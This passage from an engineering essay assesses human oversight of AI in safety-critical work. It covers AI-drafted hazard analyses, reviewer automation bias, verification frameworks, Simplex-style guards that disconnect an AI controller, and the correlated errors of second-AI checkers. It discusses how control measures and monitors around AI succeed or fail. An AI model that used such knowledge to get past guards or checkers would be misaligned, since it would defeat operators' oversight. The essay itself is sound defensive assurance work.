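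According to Siddique, a 2024 study by Charalampidou and colleagues found that about half of the unsafe commands ChatGPT-4 listed for an STPA hazard analysis needed expert correction. Much stronger models have since replaced ChatGPT-4, so this figure is a poor guide to current tools.

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models of the GPT-4o generation the same plant diagram and compared their worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86 per cent for similarity, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid, so a reviewer can't judge such a worksheet by whether it looks like a good HAZOP. This may also be true of newer models.

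The models also proposed mostly procedural safeguards, typically instructions and checks for people to carry out. An engineer who accepted them would add human checks to the plant, and each would need its own evidence that it works.

The most useful recent results come from the car industry. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on hazard cases from real engineering projects. In every case, a car produced drive force when it should not have. The models had to describe the hazard, then rate how often the situation arises (exposure), how badly people could be hurt (severity) and how well the driver or others could avoid the harm (controllability). A table in the ISO 26262 standard converts the three ratings into a safety level, which determines how strict the later engineering must be.

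The models usually identified who was at risk, but their ratings were poor. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and give rare ratings the same weight as common ones. Wu and colleagues ran each model with two kinds of prompt, for a total of 18 set-ups, and wrote a few simple rules for comparison.

| Rating | Best of the 18 set-ups | Simple rules | Set-ups that the rules beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0 |
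| Severity | 0.51 | 0.44 | 12 |
| Controllability | 0.22 | 0.15 | 13 |
| Resulting safety level | 0.26 | 0.17 | 5 |

The lowest score was for controllability, which depends on whether a person could intervene in time. An AI that drafts a safety study of the terminal might therefore be least reliable when judging how much to credit the operator.

Prompting the models to write out their reasoning before answering made them more likely to dismiss real hazards. They wrongly rated 41 per cent of safety-relevant cases as needing no special safety measures, compared with 15 per cent without written reasoning. A reviewer may nonetheless find the written reasoning reassuring. The highest overall accuracy, 53 per cent, still came from a set-up with written reasoning, probably because many cases in the data need no special measures.

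The test covered only one malfunction, and newer models may do better. It may also have counted some omissions against the models unfairly. In one published example, the experts' answer includes a downhill road, but the printed scenario doesn't mention a slope.

### Engineers with and without the AI's draft

Scores for the AI alone don't measure what an engineer would do with its draft. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) came closer to studying this in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, which compared several ways for people and ChatGPT to share an STPA of an emergency brake and of a system that manages electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT was inadequate without human intervention but might outperform human experts if the process was carefully designed. This was a case study with an early model, so it is better evidence for trying different arrangements than for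 choosing any particular one.

An AI draft could plausibly widen an engineer's view. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) points out that engineers' own confirmation bias makes them miss failures, and that an AI may suggest possibilities they would not have considered. But the paper's evaluation counts how many of the AI's suggestions an engineer accepts as valid, and that count cannot reveal a hazard that both the engineer and the AI missed.

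Siddique's model predicts that people who review an AI's list do worse than people who work alone. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which those who used AI did 19 percentage points worse on tasks beyond its abilities. The consultants were not safety engineers, and Siddique calls for controlled studies of hazard analysis itself. An engineering office could run a small study on an old project whose hazards are now well understood. Half the engineers would start with a blank sheet and half with the AI's draft, and the office would count how many of the known hazards each group found.

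### Code that passes its tests

AI-written code is easier to check than a hazard list because a tester can run it. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025), which reviews research on software in general, reports that such code often contains bugs and security weaknesses. It may also ignore a team's naming and style conventions, which makes it harder for reviewers to read.

The programmers in Dissanayake's trial left most of the silent defects unfixed. They worked on ordinary Python tasks, whereas engineers who write safety-related software normally trace each piece of code and each test to a written requirement. Tracing should help a reviewer notice code that does the wrong thing. It helps much less if the AI wrote both the code and the tests from the same misreading of the requirement, because the wrong code will pass the tests.

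Assessors should also be careful with figures from companies that sell review tools. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners write on the subject, lists among its sources a press release from CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. CodeRabbit says in the release that AI-written code has about 1.7 times as many issues as human code. Even if that is right, the figure does not measure how many of those issues a reviewer catches.

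### Correct answers to narrow questions

An AI can omit a danger because the engineer asked about something else. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested four models on 64 written descriptions of chest scans. Each described a small nodule and a life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked for all significant findings, the models reported the dangerous one almost every time, but when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they reported it in only 8 to 53 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The two models that omitted the dangerous finding most often completed the nodule work-up in about nine cases out of ten.

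Stronger models did not reliably avoid the problem. In a smaller test, GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding in its valid responses to the narrow request, while Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in most cases, even when told not to. The effect was weaker in driving scenarios. Shin used AI models to judge the responses and did not test hazard analysis, so the percentages do not apply to engineering offices. Engineers do, however, ask AI the same kind of question. An AI asked to size a relief valve for a blocked outlet might do so correctly but not mention that, according to the data sheet, the vessel is too weak for the set pressure.

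The reviewer can also miss problems that fall outside the question they were asked. Shin cites a study in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning because they were asked whether the patient had a melanoma. Similarly, an engineer asked to "check this calculation" may not look for problems outside it.

In 24 of the scan scenarios, Shin gave a second model the original description and the narrow report, and asked it to flag anything critical missing from the report. The second model found every omission. In 24 other scenarios with no second danger, it raised three false alerts. However, the omitted facts were all in the original description, so this result does not show that a second model would find a hazard missing from the plant's documents.

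### Deciding how to check each piece of work

Tan (2026) argues in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that having an engineer review everything an AI produces is too crude, because automatic checks are better for some work and AI should not be used for other work. Tan's framework divides a project into units small enough for one kind of check to suit the whole unit, then assigns each unit to one of six arrangements.

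| Arrangement | When it applies | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | The AI makes the item, and a program can test it against an approved written rule | Every accepted item meets the rule, if the checker works correctly |
| Statistical acceptance | Similar items recur, and a sample with trusted answers has set the threshold for acceptance | The error rate among accepted items is below a stated limit, with stated confidence |
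| Person accepts an AI draft | Neither of those checks is available | An authorised person accepted the draft |
| Person decides with AI advice | The AI may contribute but may not produce the final item | An authorised person made the decision |
| Established tool | A validated tool already does the job and AI would add nothing worthwhile | No AI output replaces the tool's |
| No AI | AI cannot usefully contribute, or the company does not allow it | No AI output entered the work |

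In the relief-valve office, an established program would calculate the valve's size. An engineer would decide which emergencies the valve must handle, perhaps with suggestions from an AI. The AI might draft the written summary, which an engineer would accept or correct.

Statistical acceptance needs as much evidence as a trial with planted errors. Supporting an error rate below 1 per cent takes 299 accepted items without an error, and supporting a rate below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. The result applies only to one version of the AI and one kind of work, so engineers can't use statistical acceptance for a one-off design.

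An automatic check is only as good as its rule. If the rule for relief valves leaves out fire, a valve can pass every check and still be too small to protect the vessel in a fire. Tan therefore treats writing the rule as a separate unit of work, which a person usually has to approve. Telling reviewers to look only at what the program does not check is also risky, because the program and the reviewer may each appear to have done the job fully while some things go unchecked by both.

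Tan also works out when a checked AI process does better than the existing one. If the check accepts a share *a* of the AI's outputs, the existing process would get a share *h* of those same cases wrong, and a share *e* of the accepted outputs are wrong, then

reduction in error rate = *a* × (*h* − *e*).

Suppose the check accepts 80 per cent of the AI's calculations, 1 per cent of those are wrong, and engineers would have got 2 per cent of the same cases wrong. The error rate then falls by 0.8 percentage points, or 80 fewer wrong calculations in every 10,000. But if the check accepts mainly easy cases, of which engineers would have got only 0.8 per cent wrong, there are 16 more wrong calculations in every 10,000 than before. Both results assume that engineers handle the rejected cases as well as they used to, which may not hold if they have already seen the AI's rejected answer.

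### The wing spar

Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of part of an aluminium wing spar, the beam that runs along the inside of a wing. The analysis had 17 units. One used an automatic check and six used established tools. A person accepted AI drafts in four and made decisions with AI advice in the other six. Tan fixed the criteria and tools before starting.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program to generate the spar's geometry, without access to the checking program or a reference design. The checking program ran the AI's program and measured the resulting shape, including its holes and stiffeners. Tan had tested the checking program on 32 cases, including deliberately altered designs that it had to reject. The AI's design passed all 23 checks on the first attempt, and Tan then judged separately whether the geometry suited the analysis.

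Established software calculated the stresses by dividing the spar into small elements. If such a calculation is reliable, the result should barely change when the elements are made smaller, a property called convergence. Tan allowed the stress to change by at most 5 per cent between the medium and fine divisions. In the flange, the spar's outer strip, it rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals, a change of 26 per cent relative to the finer result. The stress in a stiffener also exceeded the limit, changing by 16 per cent.

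Even the higher flange stress was only 53 per cent of the metal's yield strength, so a hurried reviewer might well have approved it. Under Tan's rule, a low stress could not count as a pass unless the calculation had converged. The stress results had not converged, so the automatic evaluation passed none of the four stress criteria and referred them to an engineer for judgement. The evidence was insufficient, but this does not mean that the spar was unsafe. Both buckling criteria passed because those results had converged and were well above the required margin.

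The approved rule also had a gap. Tan had excluded the area where the spar is clamped, expecting an unreliable stress peak there, but another peak appeared at the tip, where the load enters. A later check suggested that the flange's problem was confined to its ends, but was inconclusive for the stiffener. Tan left the verdicts unchanged. Although the rule was incomplete, setting it in advance kept anyone from adjusting it afterwards to get a pass.

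Tan's case is one run by one researcher, who also approved the criteria and made the final judgements. A single accepted design gives almost no information about how often the AI would succeed. Tan had no manual analysis for comparison and claims no saving in time and no proof of structural safety. The larger limitation for an assessor of human oversight is that ten of the 17 units still depended on a person. For those units, the framework guarantees that someone with authority made the decision, but not that the decision was right. Tan planted no errors in the AI's drafts or advice, so the case does not show whether that person would have caught one.

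### Qualifying the tool or the workflow

Engineers already have a procedure for deciding how far to trust software that helps them build other software. In aviation, this is tool qualification under DO-330, which the US Federal Aviation Administration recognises. According to Tan, the level of qualification depends on how the tool could affect the software's development and on how critical that software is. A tool that writes flight software generally needs more evidence than one that only tests it, because the first can insert an error, while the second can fail to find one.

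An engineer can still apply a qualified tool to the wrong problem. For example, a qualified stress program can accurately solve a model with the load in the wrong place. Qualification also suits tools that give repeatable results in a fixed configuration, whereas a language model may answer the same question differently each time and its supplier may replace it within months. A company might instead rely on EASA's exemption for tools whose output someone fully and independently verifies. The company then relies entirely on the reviewer to catch the tool's errors, and it needs evidence that the review is both full and independent.

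A draft international specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, has an annex on AI-based software tools. Siddique, writing about the committee draft, objects that it treats an AI's output as either correct or incorrect and then focuses on whether people can catch the errors. This leaves out the competence shadow, which a plausible but incomplete list can cause even if it contains no errors. Siddique therefore argues that companies should qualify the workflow, meaning who works first, what each person sees and how much time they have, because the same tool can improve one workflow and make another worse.

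The argument is sound within its limits, but there is no agreed test for a workflow, and Siddique's own estimates of the damage are illustrative. Faults in the tool also matter. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to an AI safety-analysis tool and finds hazards such as unlogged requests to the AI, documents attributed to different model versions, and reports issued with unresolved validation errors. A company can test for all of these before any engineer reviews a draft. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence about both the tool and the workflow.

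Engineers can improve their workflow without using less AI. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* argues against asking for a whole hazard list in one prompt, because the output is hard to trace. It proposes that engineers lead the work through explicit checkpoints. Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, warn against both relying too much on these tools and rejecting them without good reason.

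### Evidence behind a signature

Siddique points out that two failure tables can look identical even though engineers reasoned through one and only edited the AI's draft of the other. The signatures will look the same too. Tan's framework requires a record of what the AI contributed and of who accepted its draft, by what authority, for what reasons and on what evidence. An assessor should ask for this record and some additional information.

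| Ask for | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The reviewer's own notes or hazard list, dated before they opened the AI's draft | Whether they thought about the case independently |
| The origin of each entry, with the AI's version and the prompt | How much of the analysis rests on what the AI happened to find |
| The documents from which the reviewer took the input data | Whether one wrong input could have misled both the AI and the reviewer |
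| Acceptance criteria, dated before the results | Whether anyone relaxed a criterion to get a pass |
| Reasons for accepting, changing and rejecting entries | Whether the reviewer engaged with the content |
| A list of what software checks and what the reviewer checks | Whether anything falls between them |
| Time spent, compared with the time a proper review takes | Whether a real review was possible |
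| Warnings still open at the time of signing | Whether the reviewer knew about them and had grounds to proceed |
| A draft that the reviewer refused to sign, and what happened next | Whether the reviewer can really refuse |

A conscientious reviewer could supply all of this and still miss hazards, so the assessor should also ask for a test with planted omissions. The office should take completed hazard studies of similar plants, remove 30 known hazards of the kind the AI has left out before, and give the shortened lists to reviewers as AI drafts. Suppose the reviewers restore 12 of the 30, while equally experienced colleagues who work without a draft find 24. The reviewers' signatures would then be weak evidence that a list is complete, and the office would have reason to stop showing them the AI's draft first.

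## Repairing or replacing a human check that fails

Suppose the terminal's operators press reset in three trials out of ten when the AI wrongly blames a sensor. The owner can change the operators' task, change how the company trains and organises them, base the safety claim on equipment that doesn't depend on them, or leave the AI out. The first two options usually cost least, but the evidence for them is mixed.

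### Judging before the AI answers

People who make their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer have something to compare it with. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with 150 people who read witness statements and rated a defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In the third case, the AI's rating contradicted the statements. Among people who judged before seeing that rating, 66 per cent were right, compared with 37 per cent of those who saw it first.

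Most of the benefit disappeared once the first group saw the AI's wrong answer and could revise their own. Only 43 per cent were then right, against 34 per cent of the group that saw the AI's answer first, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 74 people in the first group, only ten agreed with the AI, but 32 settled on "medium". Even partial persuasion matters in practice, because an operator who half believes a sensor is faulty may not close the valve.

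Other results are also mixed. In the randomised experiment *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers who made their own judgement first were less likely to adopt misleading advice. But the trial with 48 physicians found no overall gain, and *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. That study tested three measures meant to make people think before accepting the AI's advice, and all three failed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that users often found the most effective measures of this kind frustrating, which gives staff a reason to work around them.

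The terminal could set its display to withhold the AI's diagnosis until the operator had read both gauges and entered whether the level was rising. An entry of "rising" would close the valve, so the AI's explanation would come too late to influence that decision. This would cause some needless stops, and operators would lose the AI's help when it is right. In the two cases where Agudo and colleagues gave people a correct AI rating, 63 per cent of those who saw it first judged both cases correctly, compared with 35 per cent of those who judged without it.

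### Explanations and confidence figures

Suppliers often offer to display the AI's reasons or its confidence. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), neither reliably helps people decide when to trust an AI, and both can increase over-reliance. Explanations that contrast the AI's answer with an alternative reduce over-reliance, but people then reject more good advice. Tan cites a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, correct or not.

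*AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. The explanation "Sensor fault: reading inconsistent with the flow model" doesn't save that effort, because the operator would have to reconstruct the model to check it. Showing two gauge readings side by side, each with its trend over the last ten minutes, would make checking easier than diagnosing the fault unaided.

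Telling reviewers how accurate the system has been may also help. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, the algorithm's verdict shifted reviewers' threshold for declaring a match by 0.45 when they had no accuracy figure, by 0.25 when they were told it was 95 per cent accurate, and by 0.16 when they were told 65 per cent. The 0.45 comes from a separate study, so the comparison is loose. The accuracy figure also has to remain true. In the heart-sound trial, physicians had been told that their failing AI was 96 per cent accurate.

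Xu and colleagues instead had people answer parts of a question without seeing the AI's answer. People who saw the AI's suggestions benefited mainly on the questions the AI had got right, but those who answered the parts did not. For the terminal, this suggests asking the operator "Is the second gauge rising?" instead of "Accept this diagnosis?"

### Fewer alarms and more time

The terminal's operator hears 120 false alarms for every real one. Suppose the owner installs three gauges and sounds the alarm when any two read high. If each gauge gives a false high reading once a month and the fault lasts an hour, two faults will overlap about once in ten years. The operator then hears roughly one false alarm for each real one. If each gauge misses a real rise one time in 50, at least two will miss it, and the alarm will fail to sound, about one time in 850.

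Both results assume that the gauges fail independently, which would not be true if one technician had miscalibrated all three. The alarm would sound only about once in five years, so operators would need drills to remember what to do.

Giving the operator more time is easier. When several alarms sound, the operator needs 16 minutes but has only 15. In the 20-metre tank used for the earlier calculations, the level rises 0.04 metres a minute, so setting the alarm 0.2 metres lower adds five minutes and gives up 1 per cent of the tank's capacity. The operator then has enough time, but will still press reset if they believe the AI's diagnosis.

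### Training, watches and a second person

Training works better when trainees experience the AI's failures than when they only hear about them. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. Teaching people about their biases has worked less reliably. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one randomised trial in which it reduced mental health professionals' diagnostic errors, and a study of medical students in which it did not.

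*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular work without the AI to preserve skills, but it is a position paper and reports no trial of these measures. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors when they later worked without it, so an operator who practises diagnosing level faults unaided should learn the true cause after each exercise.

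If people can watch a quiet display for only about half an hour, as in the studies Bainbridge cited, a ten-hour transfer takes about 20 watches. Two operators could alternate, but each handover would be another chance to miss a reading that had stopped changing. Shorter watches suit a task that requires continuous attention, but a terminal that needs them should probably automate the watching.

Adding a second person helps in some arrangements. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, people searched images for a rare letter. In one experiment, when the second inspector did not see the first's marks, pairs working one after the other found an average of 6.1 of nine targets, compared with 3.2 for people working alone. The pairs found more even though the second inspectors spent less time on each image than the first.

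Having a second person watch the same automation at the same time may add little. The same paper describes simulations of a chemical plant in which people checked the automation less when they had a partner. In one simulation, the pair together checked no more of its decisions than one person working alone. A second terminal operator would therefore be more useful doing a separate task, such as measuring the tank level every hour with another instrument, than watching the same screen.

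Pay and authority also affect whether operators intervene. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), 180 people classified images with AI advice. Dynamic incentives reduced over-reliance, but fixed ones encouraged people to game the scheme. A flat bonus for every override would probably produce needless overrides. The company would do better to remove reasons not to intervene, for example by not paying throughput bonuses to people who supervise transfers and by backing operators whose stops prove unnecessary. These protections cost little, but they cannot help an operator who sincerely believes the sensor is faulty.

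### How an automatic guard works

All these repairs leave the tank dependent on someone's judgement, and the company must retest after each one. The owner can instead install a guard, a simple device that limits what the AI can do. At the terminal it would work as follows:

1. The AI sends a command, such as "keep the inlet valve open".
2. The guard reads its own level sensor and calculates how high the fuel would rise if the valve began to close now.
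3. If that level is safe, the AI's command takes effect.
4. If it is not, the guard disconnects the AI and switches to a fallback controller, which stops the pump and closes a separate valve.
5. The AI stays disconnected until an operator has checked the tank and reset the guard.

The guard must act while the fallback can still succeed. The latest safe point, measured down from the overfill level, is

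distance = rate of rise × (reaction time + closing time) + gauge error.

If the level rises by 0.04 metres a minute, the guard takes up to one minute to react, the valve takes two minutes to close and the gauge may be wrong by 0.1 metres, the distance is 0.04 × 3 + 0.1 = 0.22 metres. With the original alarm setting, the level reaches the point where the guard acts nine and a half minutes after the alarm. An operator dealing with one alarm starts to close the valve after eight minutes, before the guard acts. An operator dealing with several alarms takes 13 minutes, so the guard acts first. A faster pump that raised the level by 0.06 metres a minute would increase the distance to 0.28 metres, so the site would have to reset the guard before using that pump.

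Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback controller can be much less capable than the AI. The terminal's fallback only has to be able to stop filling a tank, not fill it efficiently.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a system in which a monitor switches control from a learned controller to a fallback when conditions become unsafe. They tested it on a small rover and on a pendulum that a motor must keep upright, and in both the fallback prevented failures caused by the learned controller. The monitor can return control to the AI when conditions are safe again, but they warn that repeated switching or communication delays can make a system unstable. They also ran the AI and the safety functions on one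 chip, separated by software. A plant operator who wanted to treat the safety functions as independent of the AI would need to consider what happens if that chip fails.

The guard also changes where a company must focus its verification effort. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) describe one allocation in which the simple monitor must meet aviation's strictest level of development rigour, while the complex function meets a much lower one. They caution that checking whether an output falls within a permitted range may not show that it is safe, and that a more elaborate monitor is harder to verify. Their pattern also assumes that losing the function does little harm. A system that fills a tank can simply stop, but an aircraft that disconnects its AI needs a backup that can fly it.

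### Bloomfield and Rushby's argument

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in critical software, make the general case for guards in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). They argue that testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that critical systems require, so engineers must also understand why a component will behave safely, and that they lack this understanding of learned components. They conclude that when engineers can give only weak assurance for a component, the architecture must generally provide another component to compensate. A strongly assured guard can compensate because checking a result is often simpler than producing it.

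By this reasoning, adding an operator to a weakly assured AI doesn't solve the problem, since nobody can give strong assurance for the operator either. Bloomfield and Rushby also criticise safety plans that rely on adjusting the AI model itself, comparing them to a fox guarding the henhouse. Regulators seem to take a similar view. *GURU* (2026) reports that the NRC expects physics-based models rather than learned ones in roles significant to nuclear safety.

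The argument depends on having something simple to check. A fuel level is easy to measure, but a driverless car's guard has to locate pedestrians, which may require machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, accept this limit. They note that simple emergency braking covers only some of the danger, citing a study that sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories. The guard can also intervene when the AI's plan was safe, so engineers have to design the guard and the AI together.

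Sometimes the owner can restrict the AI's operating range until a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby give the examples of a drone that conventional navigation equipment keeps inside a fixed block of airspace, and an autonomous shuttle bus that no longer needs sophisticated perception because it runs on its own isolated track. The terminal could set a flow meter to stop the pump after a fixed volume, smaller than the empty space in the tank. This would limit the effect of any AI error during the transfer, provided someone had measured the starting level correctly.

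In an engineering office, a program that tests each design against written rules does a similar job, as in Tan's wing-spar project.

### A second AI as the checker

Where no simple rule exists, a company may have a second AI review the first one's work. Using the same model for both offers limited protection, because identical copies share their faults. A model from another company might seem independent.

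Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models make the same errors, using more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. When two more accurate models were both wrong, they agreed more often, even if different companies had made them. A model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked the errors it shared with them as correct.

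These percentages show that when both models are wrong, they often agree, so the company gets no warning. They don't measure how often a checker misses an error, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong.

Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine votes worth

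9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. This is the same correction that a tester applies to repeated trials on one operator. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9 per cent of the time. Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, which may exaggerate the problem, but other subjects give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84 per cent of the time and the best single model 90 per cent.

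A second model can find errors that the first one missed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by one AI model. Two reviews by that model found 43 per cent of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different model found 57 per cent. Two reviews by the best outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer and not from combining different models. Song also warns that the records for the same-model reviews are unverified.

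An AI reviewer is therefore a reasonable addition to an engineering office, where each extra error found is useful. But the mixed pair still missed 43 per cent of the errors, and the company would have to measure how often both models miss the same error before claiming that the second reduces risk.

### Leaving the AI out

Some systems have a human check that nobody can repair and no usable guard to replace it. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that adding a person to such systems can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot perform the oversight these policies assign to them, so the policies legitimise faulty systems, create a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies escape responsibility. Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all,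 produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption.

Green wrote about government decisions, but a nominal human check can also make an unsuitable engineering system easier to accept. The European Commission's examples exclude one anomaly detector from the high-risk category partly because an operator checks its results. An experiment in *Putting a human in the loop* supports part of Green's argument. People were seven percentage points more likely to choose an algorithm's advice when they could adjust it, and they felt more confident in the results, but accuracy fell.

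Human review can succeed. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people reviewing cases in which a court may rule against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and with its help they generally did better than either the AI alone or unaided people, though they were checking against known legal requirements.

The stronger argument for keeping a person is that a person may handle failures that nobody foresaw. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that no modern airliner has crashed because its software failed to meet its specification. Where software contributed to a crash, as with the 737 MAX, the fault lay in requirements that missed or mishandled a hazard. A guard built to the same incomplete requirements would miss that hazard too, but a person may cope with it, as a Lion Air crew did when they landed safely the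 evening before the first crash.

An operator might catch a failure that nobody has imagined, which is a reason to keep a person at the terminal. But testers cannot plant such a failure, so this benefit should not be given a number. Green's objection is then much weaker, because the owner has to show that the system is acceptable with the operator's probability of failure set at 1. If it isn't, the owner should restrict the AI or not deploy it. The AI can still run without controlling anything while the company collects evidence.

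An operator still needs a working stop button, the authority to use it and time to look around, even if the safety case claims no risk reduction from that operator. The operator should not be able to disable or bypass the guard, and the company should not blame the operator for missing problems that its own safety case assumed the operator would miss.

| What the assessment found | What to do | Risk reduction to claim for the person |
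|---|---|---|
| The person cannot act in time or has no working control | Install a guard, or provide the time and controls and repeat the assessment | None |
| The person sees only information that comes from the AI | Add an independent source and test again | None until the tests support a figure |
| People often accept wrong AI answers in trials | Record their judgement before the AI's answer appears, make it count, and test again | None until the tests support a figure |
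| Reviewers do more harm by changing correct outputs than they prevent by fixing wrong ones | End case-by-case review, but keep someone who can halt the system | None |
| A guard meets the risk target without the person | Keep the person for failures outside the guard's rules | None |
| The only remaining reason for the person is a failure that nobody can describe or test | Keep the person if the system is acceptable without them | None |
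| The person has an independent alarm, enough time and good results in realistic trials | Keep the person and retest after changes | The figure the trials support, but no better than 0.1 unless the whole alarm function meets the safety standard |
| The system meets its target only with credit that the evidence does not support | Restrict the AI until a guard is enough, or do not deploy it | None |
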